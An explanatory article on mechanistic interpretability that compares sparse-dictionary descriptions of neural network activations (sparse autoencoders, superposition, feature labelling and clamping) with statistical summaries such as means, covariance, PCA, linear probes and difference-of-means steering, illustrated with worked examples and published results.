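# Discrete Features and Aggregate Statistics as Descriptions of Neural Network Activations

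## What are the two kinds of description?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many steps of arithmetic on lists of numbers. People choose the general form of the arithmetic, and training automatically sets the millions or billions of weights in it. Nobody assigns meanings to the intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks work internally, have to work out those meanings afterwards, so they need a way to describe the activations.

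Researchers describe a network's internal states in two ways, which can give quite different pictures of the same network. A discrete description breaks each state into a few items from a large stock of recurring features. For example, the state of a network processing a French sentence about a dog might be described as "French" plus "dog", each with a strength. A distributed description summarises a collection of states through statistics, such as their average or how the numbers in them vary together.

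### Activations, layers and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes the numbers from the layer before and computes new ones. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one position in the input is called an activation. In a language model, a position is a token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Activations are long. Those in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, have 768 numbers each, according to *One dimensional vs multi dimensional features*.

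Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it. If x is the vector that enters a layer and z is what the layer computes, the vector that leaves is y = x + z. This running total is called the residual stream. In each layer, attention carries information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. In an example from Stanford teaching slides (2026), once the activation at "Jordan" also encodes that "Michael" came before, the MLP can respond to the two names together and add a vector that stands for playing basketball.

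An activation of 768 numbers is also a point in a space of 768 dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is an arrow of length one in the same space. To measure an activation along a direction, one takes their dot product, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A single coordinate corresponds to a direction with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Researchers call these coordinates neurons when the architecture makes them special, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each one.

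Studying the coordinates one at a time often makes no sense, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose we apply a random invertible linear transformation to a word embedding (the vector a model stores for a word) and the inverse transformation to the weights that come next. The model still computes the same thing, but the embedding's coordinates are completely different. We therefore have no more reason to expect meaning in those coordinates than in any other set of directions, and Elhage and colleagues say the same of the residual stream. The neurons inside an MLP do have a special status, but features need not line up with them.

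### From activations to descriptions

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* is one of many places to find the standard form of a discrete description. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) approximates an activation a as a weighted sum of candidate feature directions:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The directions d₁ to dₘ are called atoms, and together they form a dictionary shared by all activations. Each activation has its own strengths z, nearly all of them zero, so a short list of atoms can describe it even when the dictionary has many more atoms than the activation has dimensions. The usual tool for learning the dictionary and the strengths is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active atoms.

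The word "feature" has more than one meaning. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They preferred the third but acknowledged that it is slightly circular. More cautiously, a feature can be defined as a recurring unit of a discrete description, usually one direction with a strength. Under this definition, a feature may or may not also be a unit of the network.

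A distributed description summarizes many activations without listing individual units. Its simplest components are the average activation, or mean, and the covariance, a matrix that shows how much each pair of dimensions varies together. For GPT-2 Small, the covariance has 295,296 distinct entries, regardless of how many activations were used to compute it. Such a summary describes a single activation only in relative terms, such as its distance from the mean.

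### Three directions in a plane

A small case makes the difference exact. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and three features have these directions, 120 degrees apart:

- u₁ = (1, 0)
- u₂ = (−½, √3/2)
- u₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each feature is present alone, at strength 1, a third of the time. The discrete description of any activation is therefore a single item, the feature that is on.

The distributed description starts with the mean, which is (0, 0) because the three arrows sum to zero. No activation lies at that point. The variance is (1 + ¼ + ¼)/3 = ½ for the horizontal coordinate and (0 + ¾ + ¾)/3 = ½ for the vertical. The products of the two coordinates are 0, −√3/4 and √3/4, which sum to zero. The covariance matrix is therefore one half times the identity matrix, so the activations have variance ½ in every direction. A reader who had only these figures would picture a round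 cloud with no preferred direction, although the data consist of three points.

Anyone who has the three directions and their frequencies can compute the mean and covariance. The mean and covariance don't determine the directions, because rotating the triangle by any angle leaves both statistics unchanged. However, the directions are harder to obtain, because someone must first find them from the activations alone, while computing the mean and covariance requires no guess about what the units are.

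*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to show how three features can share two dimensions. When only u₁ is on, the measurement along u₁ is 1 and the measurements along u₂ and u₃ are −½ each. A decoder that sets negative values to zero, as the common ReLU function does, therefore recovers exactly which feature is present and how strongly. The scheme depends on the features not being on at the same time. If all three are on at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as when none is on, so no decoder can tell the two situations apart.

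### Two meanings of "distributed"

The word "distributed" can be confusing because it has an older use, from a dispute about brains. Around 1969, Jerry Lettvin told a class at MIT a mock case history in which a surgeon cures a man's obsession with his mother by removing the cells that respond to her. "Grandmother cell" became the name for a neuron that responds to one specific person or object, and for years people used the idea mainly as a contrast to other theories. The rival theory, ensemble coding, says that a pattern of activity across many cells represents a grandmother. Researchers recording from patients have since found cells that fire for Jennifer Aniston or for Halle Berry, and in Berry's case the response is to her written name as well as her picture. They took this as evidence for sparse coding, in which few cells are active for each thing, and not for grandmother cells.

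Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) applied the contrast to artificial networks in *Distributed Representations*. They defined a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity, and acknowledged that it is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. A distributed representation has no such one-to-one match. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, attributes to them the stronger view that the neurons' cooperation is essentially irreducible. In the same period, neuroscientists were learning to decode quantities from the joint activity of a population of cells when no single cell carried the whole concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) traces this work to Georgopoulos and colleagues in 1986. The later study of population geometry, which examines the shape that a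 group's activity traces out, is closely related to today's statistical descriptions of networks.

In Hinton's usage, "distributed" refers to a code in which many neurons take part in representing each item. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reports van Gelder's name for this property, "extended", and notes the advantage that losing a single unit does not wipe out the concept. A distributed description, by contrast, is a researcher's choice to summarise activity statistically, and a researcher can make that choice for any code, including one with a separate neuron for every concept.

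An SAE feature is distributed over neurons in Hinton's sense, because its direction usually has nonzero values in many coordinates, but it belongs to a discrete description because it is one entry in a list. Colin and colleagues (2024) use "distributed" the same way in *Local vs distributed representations*. They took 80 neurons from ResNet50, an image classifier, and for each one derived a dictionary direction from the images that activated it most. Participants saw sets of images and had to pick which of two further images shared the visual elements of one set. Across three experiments with 560 people, the dictionary directions were easier to interpret than the neurons, especially in the deepest layers. These results favour one set of discrete units over another, although the paper's title sounds like a verdict in favour of statistical summaries.

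### Composition and superposition

Even when applied only to codes, "distributed" covers two strategies, which Olah (2023) calls composition and superposition in *Distributed Representations*. He borrows his examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who in 1989 compared ways of representing coloured shapes using neurons that are either on or off. Four shapes in four colours make sixteen objects to represent.

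A local code for four shapes in four colours needs sixteen neurons, one for each combination, such as "red triangle" or "red square". A compositional code needs eight, four for shapes and four for colours, and each object switches on one of each. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. The patterns in the dense code are arbitrary labels for whole objects. No neuron stands for a colour or a shape, and a linear readout (a weighted sum of the neurons, compared with a threshold) cannot pick out most colours or shapes.

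Compositional and dense codes both use fewer neurons than the local code, and older accounts placed all three on one scale from local to distributed. Olah argues that they save neurons in opposite ways. Composition relies on independent features that combine freely. The code must distinguish about 2ⁿ combinations of n such features, so m on-off neurons can represent only m of them. If the features never occur together, the same m neurons can label up to 2ᵐ of them, which is maximum superposition. A network cannot get the full benefit of both, but it can get some of each when features are sparse (usually absent), because most combinations then rarely occur and the space they would have taken is free for other features.

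Composition lets a discrete description cover sixteen objects with eight entries, and the reduction grows quickly with more properties. A known weakness is the binding problem. If a red triangle and a blue square appear together, the compositional code switches on "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square" but doesn't record which colour goes with which shape. A local code avoids this problem because it has a separate entry for each kind of object, but it needs more entries.

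A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features on two neurons, rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron responds to both features (it is polysemantic), but the two feature directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original code without loss. Superposition in the strict sense requires more features than dimensions, so the feature directions can't all be perpendicular.

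### The two hypotheses behind the discrete description

Any attempt to list directions assumes the linear representation hypothesis. In the version of Elhage and colleagues, networks represent features as directions in activation space, and when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear, so the features may be complicated functions of the input. In the standard example, from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

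How true this is depends heavily on what one tests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a set of word embeddings, scored 75% on early analogy tests but under 30% on a larger benchmark. They also describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that used the activations to predict whether each square was black or white were only 62–75% accurate. When the categories were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, accuracy reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers. Someone who tested only the colours might have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

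Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. They regard the strong form as refuted, partly because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that the earlier definition had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He argued that only the second matters, meaning that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A feature with several dimensions can do both, so this reading is compatible with the circle. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

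Under the superposition hypothesis, networks also represent more features than they have dimensions, using directions that are nearly perpendicular. A space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not fully perpendicular, measuring one feature picks up a little of every other feature that overlaps with it. This interference stays low when features are sparse, because few of them are on at once.

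Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in very small networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When every feature was usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Triangles like the one above also appear in such networks. These experiments show that training can lead to superposition, though the researchers said it was very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

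*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes between storing a feature (linear representation) and being able to read it (linear accessibility). Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features, each on with probability p independently of the other, share one dimension, so that the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear estimate of either feature from h explains half its variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are on, and it explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. If a linear classifier fails to detect a feature, that is therefore only weak evidence that the feature is absent.

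### Faithfulness and usefulness

*Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the large dictionaries that SAEs recover from real language models as direct evidence of superposition. This inference holds only if the recovered directions are features of the network. *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises the possibility that an SAE may instead impose a new coordinate system that only makes the activations easier to describe. Because a description can be useful without matching the network, usefulness and accuracy need separate tests.

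Faithfulness is how closely a description matches what the network uses in its computation. The best test is intervention, which means changing the part of the activation that the description identifies and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as the description implies. Usefulness is how much better somebody can do a particular task with the description than with the best alternative.

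In Olah's local code, a description can be useful without being faithful. The sum of the four neurons for red objects is 1 when a red object is present and 0 otherwise, which makes it a perfect linear detector of red. Yet the code has no "red" feature, only neurons for whole objects. If the next layer responds only to the "red triangle" neuron, swapping a red square for a blue one changes the sum from 1 to 0 but doesn't change the network's output.

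Between a successful readout and a real explanation lie several grades of evidence. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature:

1. Some decoder can predict the feature from the activation better than a guess made without it.
2. A stated class of decoder can recover its value accurately.
3. A method has identified the direction itself.
4. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour.
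5. Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. The account predicts the results of interventions to which nobody fitted it.

Meeting one level does not guarantee meeting the earlier ones. For instance, a substitute can preserve behaviour without reproducing the original computation, and a researcher can read a feature's value accurately without having found the direction the network uses. The red detector fully meets the first two levels but fails the fifth.

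A description can also be faithful without being useful. For example, an atom might be active on French text, and removing it from the activations might make the network stop replying in French. The description would then have passed a serious causal test. But an ordinary language-identification program may already flag French documents without error from the text alone, in which case the atom adds nothing to that task.

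## How are discrete repeated features recovered?

Researchers who want a discrete description start with only a large collection of activations and must find both the atoms and their strengths. They search for a dictionary that can closely rebuild every activation from just a few atoms. This is called sparse dictionary learning. Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to natural images in 1996, long before anyone tried it on a language model.

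Sparsity matters because a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways. In the triangle example, the three atoms sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the activation. The strengths (1, 0, 0), (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (2, 1, 1) all give u₁. Only (1, 0, 0) uses a single atom, so a preference for fewer active atoms selects it.

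Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives conditions under which a sparse list can be recovered correctly. If at most K of N features are active at once and the atoms are suitably spread out, about K × log(N/K) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 Small with 16,896 atoms, about 40 of them active at a time. For those figures, K × log(N/K) is roughly 240 before the constant factor. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so recovery is at least plausible.

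The classical method, sparse coding, alternates between two steps. It holds the dictionary fixed and solves for the best strengths for each activation, then holds the strengths fixed and improves the dictionary. The first step is slow because it solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation. A sparse autoencoder instead computes the strengths for all activations with a single formula.

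### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation a into a list of strengths z:

z = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

The matrix W has one row for each atom, and b and c are learned offsets, or biases. Each row acts as a detector. Its dot product with the activation gives a reading for one atom, c shifts the reading, and the ReLU sets it to zero if it is negative. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the atoms:

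â = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts the detectors, the atoms and the biases together to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the activations:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active atoms, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Researchers really want to limit L0, the number of active atoms, but L0 changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. They also usually keep every atom at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by lengthening the atoms and shrinking their strengths, without reducing the number of active atoms.

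In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied this design to the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, training on 8 billion activations to learn dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms. O'Neill and Klindt report that by 2024 other researchers had trained a dictionary with 16 million atoms on activations from GPT-4, and that a public collection of dictionaries covered every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models.

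A dictionary can offer far fewer features than it has atoms, because some atoms rarely or never activate. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset atoms that had stopped activating during training, to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 atoms in their main dictionary never activated in 100 million examples, and another 292 activated less than once in a million. In O'Neill and Klindt's SAE, 71% of the atoms were dead by the end of training.

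### Three ways to keep the list short

The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage, in which the SAE underestimates the strength of a feature it has identified correctly. Suppose an activation is exactly one atom at strength 1. If the SAE gives that atom a coefficient of z, the loss is (1 − z)² for the error plus λz for the penalty. With λ at 0.2, the loss is lowest at z = 0.9.

Instead of using the penalty, TopK keeps the k largest readings for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. The drawback is that every activation gets the same number of atoms, whether it comes from a full stop or a dense legal clause.

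JumpReLU gives each atom a threshold, sets readings below it to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. An ordinary ReLU with a negative bias can also filter out weak readings, but it lowers the strong ones by the size of the bias. With readings of 1 and 0.2, a JumpReLU threshold of 0.3 gives 1 and 0, while a ReLU with a bias of −0.3 gives 0.7 and 0. JumpReLU also lets the number of active atoms vary from one activation to the next.

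### What a one-pass encoder misses

Suppose an SAE for the triangle has atoms u₁, u₂ and u₃, the same three vectors as the rows of W, and all biases set to zero. An input equal to u₁ again gives readings of 1, −½ and −½. The encoder sets the negative readings to zero, so the code is (1, 0, 0) and the decoder rebuilds the input exactly.

When the first two features are on together, the input is u₁ + u₂ = (½, √3/2). The detector for u₁ gets 1 from u₁ and −½ from u₂, for a total of ½. The detector for u₂ also gives ½, and the one for u₃ gives −1. The code is (½, ½, 0). The reconstruction points in the same direction as the input but is half as long, and the squared error is 0.25.

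The code (1, 1, 0) would have rebuilt the input perfectly, and a solver that searches for the best nonnegative strengths with these atoms would find it. So the error comes from interference rather than from the dictionary. Each detector picks up part of the other feature. Doubling the weights in W would give (1, 1, 0) for the pair, but it would also give (2, 0, 0) for u₁ alone.

O'Neill and Klindt prove that no choice of weights lets a ReLU encoder fully solve the problem. If the encoder is correct whenever one feature is on, then before the ReLU, that feature's reading equals its strength and all other readings are zero or negative. The readings are linear, so they add when two features are on. Both features then come out right only if each one's detector reads exactly zero for the other. This must hold for every pair, so each detector has to ignore every feature except its own, which requires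 as many dimensions as there are features. Under superposition, there are fewer dimensions than features, so the encoder makes errors on some combinations. O'Neill and Klindt call the resulting shortfall in recovery the amortisation gap.

One test used artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time. When each method had to learn both the atoms and the strengths, sparse coding matched the true strengths over 10% better than the SAE did. A compromise is to keep the SAE's learned dictionary and solve for the strengths separately for each activation.

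Bricken and colleagues had considered stronger solvers but chose the weaker encoder. An SAE scales easily to billions of activations, and because it resembles an MLP layer, it should be about as good as the network itself at extracting features. A stronger solver might find features that are present in the activations but that the network cannot use. O'Neill and Klindt think this is overcautious, because an activation deep in a transformer already results from many rounds of computation. On GPT-2 Small, they compared the usual encoder with one that has an extra hidden layer. With about 40 atoms active in both cases, the stronger encoder left 5.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.2% for the usual one. Its features were about as easy to label, which addresses the concern about interpretability, but they did not test whether GPT-2 uses the extra information.

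### Giving a feature a name

The directions found in training come without labels, so researchers usually label each one by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. This can mislead, because a direction that responds to several unrelated things may seem consistent in its strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each feature's activation range into eleven equal intervals and sampled passages from all of them.

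One of their features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. No single neuron matches the feature. The neuron whose activity correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and at least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the feature's direction.

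A feature's effect on the output can also inform its label. In a one-layer model, multiplying a feature's direction by the weights that follow shows roughly which next tokens the feature makes more likely. For the Arabic feature, these are mostly Arabic characters and fragments of them. The SAE's training did not use the model's output, so the agreement between the text that activates the feature and the tokens it makes more likely is independent evidence for the label.

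Labeling thousands of features by hand is impractical, so language models now do much of it. One model reads passages marked with how strongly a feature activates and writes a description of the feature. A model given only this description then predicts how strongly the feature will activate on new text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Bricken and colleagues based each score on 540 predictions. O'Neill and Klindt used a simpler test, in which GPT-4 predicted which of ten new examples would activate the feature.

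A low score can result from a bad description rather than a bad feature. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, one feature activated on £, € and $, but GPT-4 described it as the dollar sign, and the description scored 0.38. High scores can also mislead. If the test mixes passages where a feature is strongly active with random ones, a vague label such as "numbers" may be enough to distinguish the two groups and produce a good correlation, even though it doesn't identify which words within a passage activate the feature.

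### Changing a feature

To test what a feature does, researchers clamp it, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value while the network runs. They encode the activation, replace the strength zᵢ with the new value v, and decode. They then add back the original reconstruction error, a − â. Without this last step, the network would also lose everything that the SAE had failed to capture, and nobody could tell that damage apart from the effect of the feature. After the error is back in place, the new activation is

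a′ = a + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ

so clamping amounts to moving the activation along one atom by the difference between the new strength and the old one. Setting v to zero removes the feature, and setting it high forces the feature on. Steering with SAE features uses the same operation.

The encoder's errors carry over into this step. For the earlier input u₁ + u₂, whose code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), clamping the first feature to zero subtracts only half of u₁ and leaves ½u₁ + u₂. The encoder now outputs exactly zero for the first feature, even though half of it is still in the activation. If the network's behavior did not change, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the feature had no effect.

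When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also held features at high values while the model continued text that began with the numbers from one to ten, and the continuations matched the features' labels. These results show that at least some atoms have the effects their labels suggest, though Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic feature, along with a few others, because a simple program can recognise what it responds to.

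### Codebooks

Vector quantisation removes the continuous strengths that remain in an SAE's list. It replaces each activation with the nearest vector in a fixed codebook, so the whole description is that vector's entry number. K-means clustering works this way, and O'Neill and Klindt note that it is equivalent to a sparse code with exactly one active entry. They also cite earlier work by Klindt on image classifiers, in which K-means did better than SAEs on measures of interpretability.

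If the codebook contains u₁, u₂ and u₃, the input u₁ + u₂ is equally close to u₁ and u₂. Either choice leaves a squared error of 1, four times the SAE's. Matching the input exactly would require a fourth entry for the combination. The local code for coloured shapes has the same problem.

In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues reduced the problem by using several entries at once. In their method, called codebook features, they replace an activation with the sum of a few vectors from a larger codebook and finetune the network to work under this restriction. The later layers receive exactly this sum, so the list of entries is a complete description of the activation. However, it describes the finetuned network, whereas an SAE describes a trained network without changing it.

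A unit in a discrete network can still have more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain why with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D. The features never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron comes on for A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

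### Are the features easier to interpret?

Evidence that people find sparse codes easier to understand predates SAEs for language models. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work on word embeddings. A common test was word intrusion, in which people try to spot an intruder among words that score highly on one dimension. In a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues, people succeeded 46% of the time with dimensions from singular value decomposition, a standard way of compressing data, and 92% of the time with a sparse, nonnegative code. The two codes were about equally good at predicting human behaviour and brain scans.

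Bricken and colleagues made the comparison in a transformer. One of them rated 412 intervals of activity from 162 features and neurons for interpretability, without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about what a typical neuron represented. A single rater from the research team is weak evidence, but features also did better in automated tests. Given a description, the language model Claude could tell which tokens a feature would promote 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

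Bricken and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the layer the features cover. When they replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. They warned against reading too much into these percentages, because each further gain may require many more features. They also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. This SAE produced many features for single tokens, but they could make little sense of its other features. This suggests that the richer features found in the original model reflect something it has learned, although later work has raised doubts about whether SAE features are properties of the network.

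Neurons are a weak baseline because superposition predicts that they will be hard to interpret. A 2023 comparison on Pythia-70M also tested random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. In an MLP layer, the sparse-coding features had the highest automated interpretability scores. The first 30 or so of the 2,048 principal components were also highly interpretable, but the rest were no better than neurons. Adding the same kind of bias and ReLU to random directions did not noticeably raise their scores, so the sparse-coding features' advantage did not come merely from filtering out weak activity. In the residual stream, the sparse-coding features scored no higher than individual coordinates when the test mixed strongly activating and random passages,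 but they scored higher when each kind of passage was scored separately.

The image experiments by Colin and colleagues remain the largest test on people. They found the dictionary direction for a neuron without an SAE, by splitting the layer's activity on the neuron's top 300 images into ten nonnegative directions and keeping the one that was most often strongest. In the 2024 version, participants chose the right image 83.5% of the time for dictionary directions and 78.8% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

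Some of those trials were too easy. If the contrasting images are all monkeys, a participant can rule out the monkey without understanding what the unit responds to. A second experiment therefore drew the contrasting images from similar categories where possible and produced scores of 85.1% and 76.2%. A third added synthetic images to the photographs and produced scores of 80.0% and 74.1%. The analysis included the 393 of 560 recruits who passed the attention checks.

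The published version, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), has 481 participants and replaces the third experiment with one on VGG16, an older image classifier. Dictionary directions again did better throughout. The revision also weakens a claim about faithfulness. In 2024, Colin and colleagues reported that ResNet50 relied more on the dictionary directions than on the neurons, based on the larger drop in its output when the directions were removed. The 2026 version instead measures importance through gradients and finds no significant difference for ResNet50.

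## How are activations summarised by aggregate statistics?

Computing the statistics for a distributed description often requires no training, only a collection of activations, usually each labelled for whether some concept was present. The simplest of these statistics is a single vector.

### Means and their difference

The mean gives the centre of a set of activations but discards how far the individual activations lie from it, and in which directions. One mean on its own is hard to interpret, because much of it reflects whatever all text has in common, so researchers usually compare two. If μ₁ is the mean activation on examples with a concept and μ₀ is the mean on examples without it, the difference-of-means vector is

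δ = μ₁ − μ₀

The subtraction cancels what the two groups share on average, but it leaves in every other difference between them. If the positive reviews in a sample are also longer than the negative ones, δ mixes sentiment with length. Pairing the examples reduces this problem. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, runs each prompt through a model with and without an added instruction (to answer in JSON, for example), so that the topic is the same on both sides, and then averages the differences.

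*CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of ways to find directions, includes a method that doesn't need labels. It splits the activations into two clusters with k-means and uses the cluster centres to find a direction.

### Covariance and principal components

The covariance matrix S describes how activations spread around the mean. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the variance along any unit vector w is wᵀSw. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The variance is then 1.9 along (1, 1)/√2, where the coordinates rise together, and 0.1 along (1, −1)/√2, where one rises as the other falls.

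PCA finds these two directions, because each component after the first has the greatest variance among the directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. In the example, the first component holds 1.9 of the total variance of 2, so keeping only that component loses 5% of the variance. The lost 5% could still matter to the network, because PCA ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, regardless of why they vary.

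Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used PCA to study how Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent true and false statements. They wrote simple statements that differed in little except truth. In the two larger models, the top two components separated the true statements from the false ones when the activations came from the final punctuation mark. At the last word, however, the components sometimes grouped together all the statements that ended in "China", true or false.

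In the model with 13 billion parameters, true and false statements that one number is larger than another separated in the opposite direction from true and false statements that one number is smaller. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separated in the same direction. Someone who had studied only one set in the smaller model could have mistaken a narrower property for truth.

### Effective dimension and subspaces

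The variances along the principal components, λ₁ to λₙ, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. A common way to condense them into one number is the participation ratio:

effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective dimension is exactly k. Take a layer with ten dimensions, where one component has variance 9 and the other nine have variance 1 each. The variances sum to 18 and their squares sum to 90, so the effective dimension is 18²/90 = 3.6. The activations vary in all ten dimensions, but the effective dimension is much lower because half the variance lies along one component. It doesn't show which directions carry the variance, so two layers with an effective dimension of 3.6 can vary along different directions. It also doesn't measure the number of features, since it is 2 for the triangle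 of three features in a plane.

A subspace consists of every combination of a few chosen directions, such as the top ten principal components. It doesn't record how much the activations vary along each direction. Projecting an activation onto the subspace keeps only the part that lies inside it. Unlike a dictionary, a subspace has no preferred axes. For example, a plane that contains the directions for "French" and "dog" also contains every mixture of the two, and nothing in the plane distinguishes the original directions from the mixtures. Researchers also use subspaces and covariances to compute scores that compare one network's activations with another's.

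### How a linear probe uses the mean and the covariance

A linear probe scores an activation by its dot product with a direction w and compares the score with a threshold. Suppose the activations with and without a concept have the same covariance S. The average scores of the two classes differ by w·δ, and within each class the scores have a standard deviation of √(wᵀSw). In standard deviations, the separation between the classes is

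separation = w·δ / √(wᵀSw)

Lengthening w does not change this ratio, so we can hold wᵀSw at 1 and look for the largest w·δ. At the maximum, any small change in w that leaves wᵀSw unchanged must also leave w·δ unchanged. That happens only when Sw points along δ, so the best direction is

w ∝ S⁻¹δ

This is the linear discriminant that Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. When the variance is the same in every direction, it reduces to δ.

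If the concept shifts only the first of the two correlated coordinates in the earlier example, then δ = (1, 0), and reading that coordinate alone gives a separation of 1. The formula gives w ∝ (1, −0.9), about 42 degrees away from δ. Using w = (1, −0.9) keeps the gap between the average scores at 1 but reduces the variance of the score to 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19. The standard deviation is then 0.44, so the separation rises to about 2.3. If the classes are Gaussian and equally common, accuracy rises from 69% to 87%.

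The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, yet the probe gives it almost as much weight as the first. It rises and falls with the noise in the first coordinate, so subtracting it removes most of that noise. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers about this effect in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their simplest example, one recording channel picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, giving them weights of equal size. A surgeon who used those weights to locate brain function might cut in the wrong place.

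Their remedy is to multiply the decoder's weights by the covariance of the data, which recovers how strongly the signal appears in each channel. In the worked example, multiplying the weights (1, −0.9) by the covariance S gives (0.19, 0), which points along δ. So the direction that best detects a concept may differ from the direction in which the concept moves activations.

### Steering along the mean difference

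Steering with the difference of means adds a multiple of δ to the activation while the network runs:

a′ = a + αδ

This is much like clamping an SAE feature, with δ in place of an atom. Xie tried it on Gemma 2 with prompts that lacked their usual formatting instruction. Without the instruction to write in lowercase, the model never did so. With steering, it did so 95.6% of the time, compared with 80% when it received the instruction in words. For JSON output, steering reached 97.6%. Every steered JSON answer began with "fastjson", but adding that word to the prompt worked less well than steering, so the vector seems to do more than prompt that one word. The figures come from a single run.

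Marks and Tegmark compared δ with the direction found by training a logistic regression probe on the labelled examples. They derived both directions from true and false statements about cities, then shifted a model's activations along each direction to make it treat false statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, δ scored 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13, although the two kinds of probe had classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

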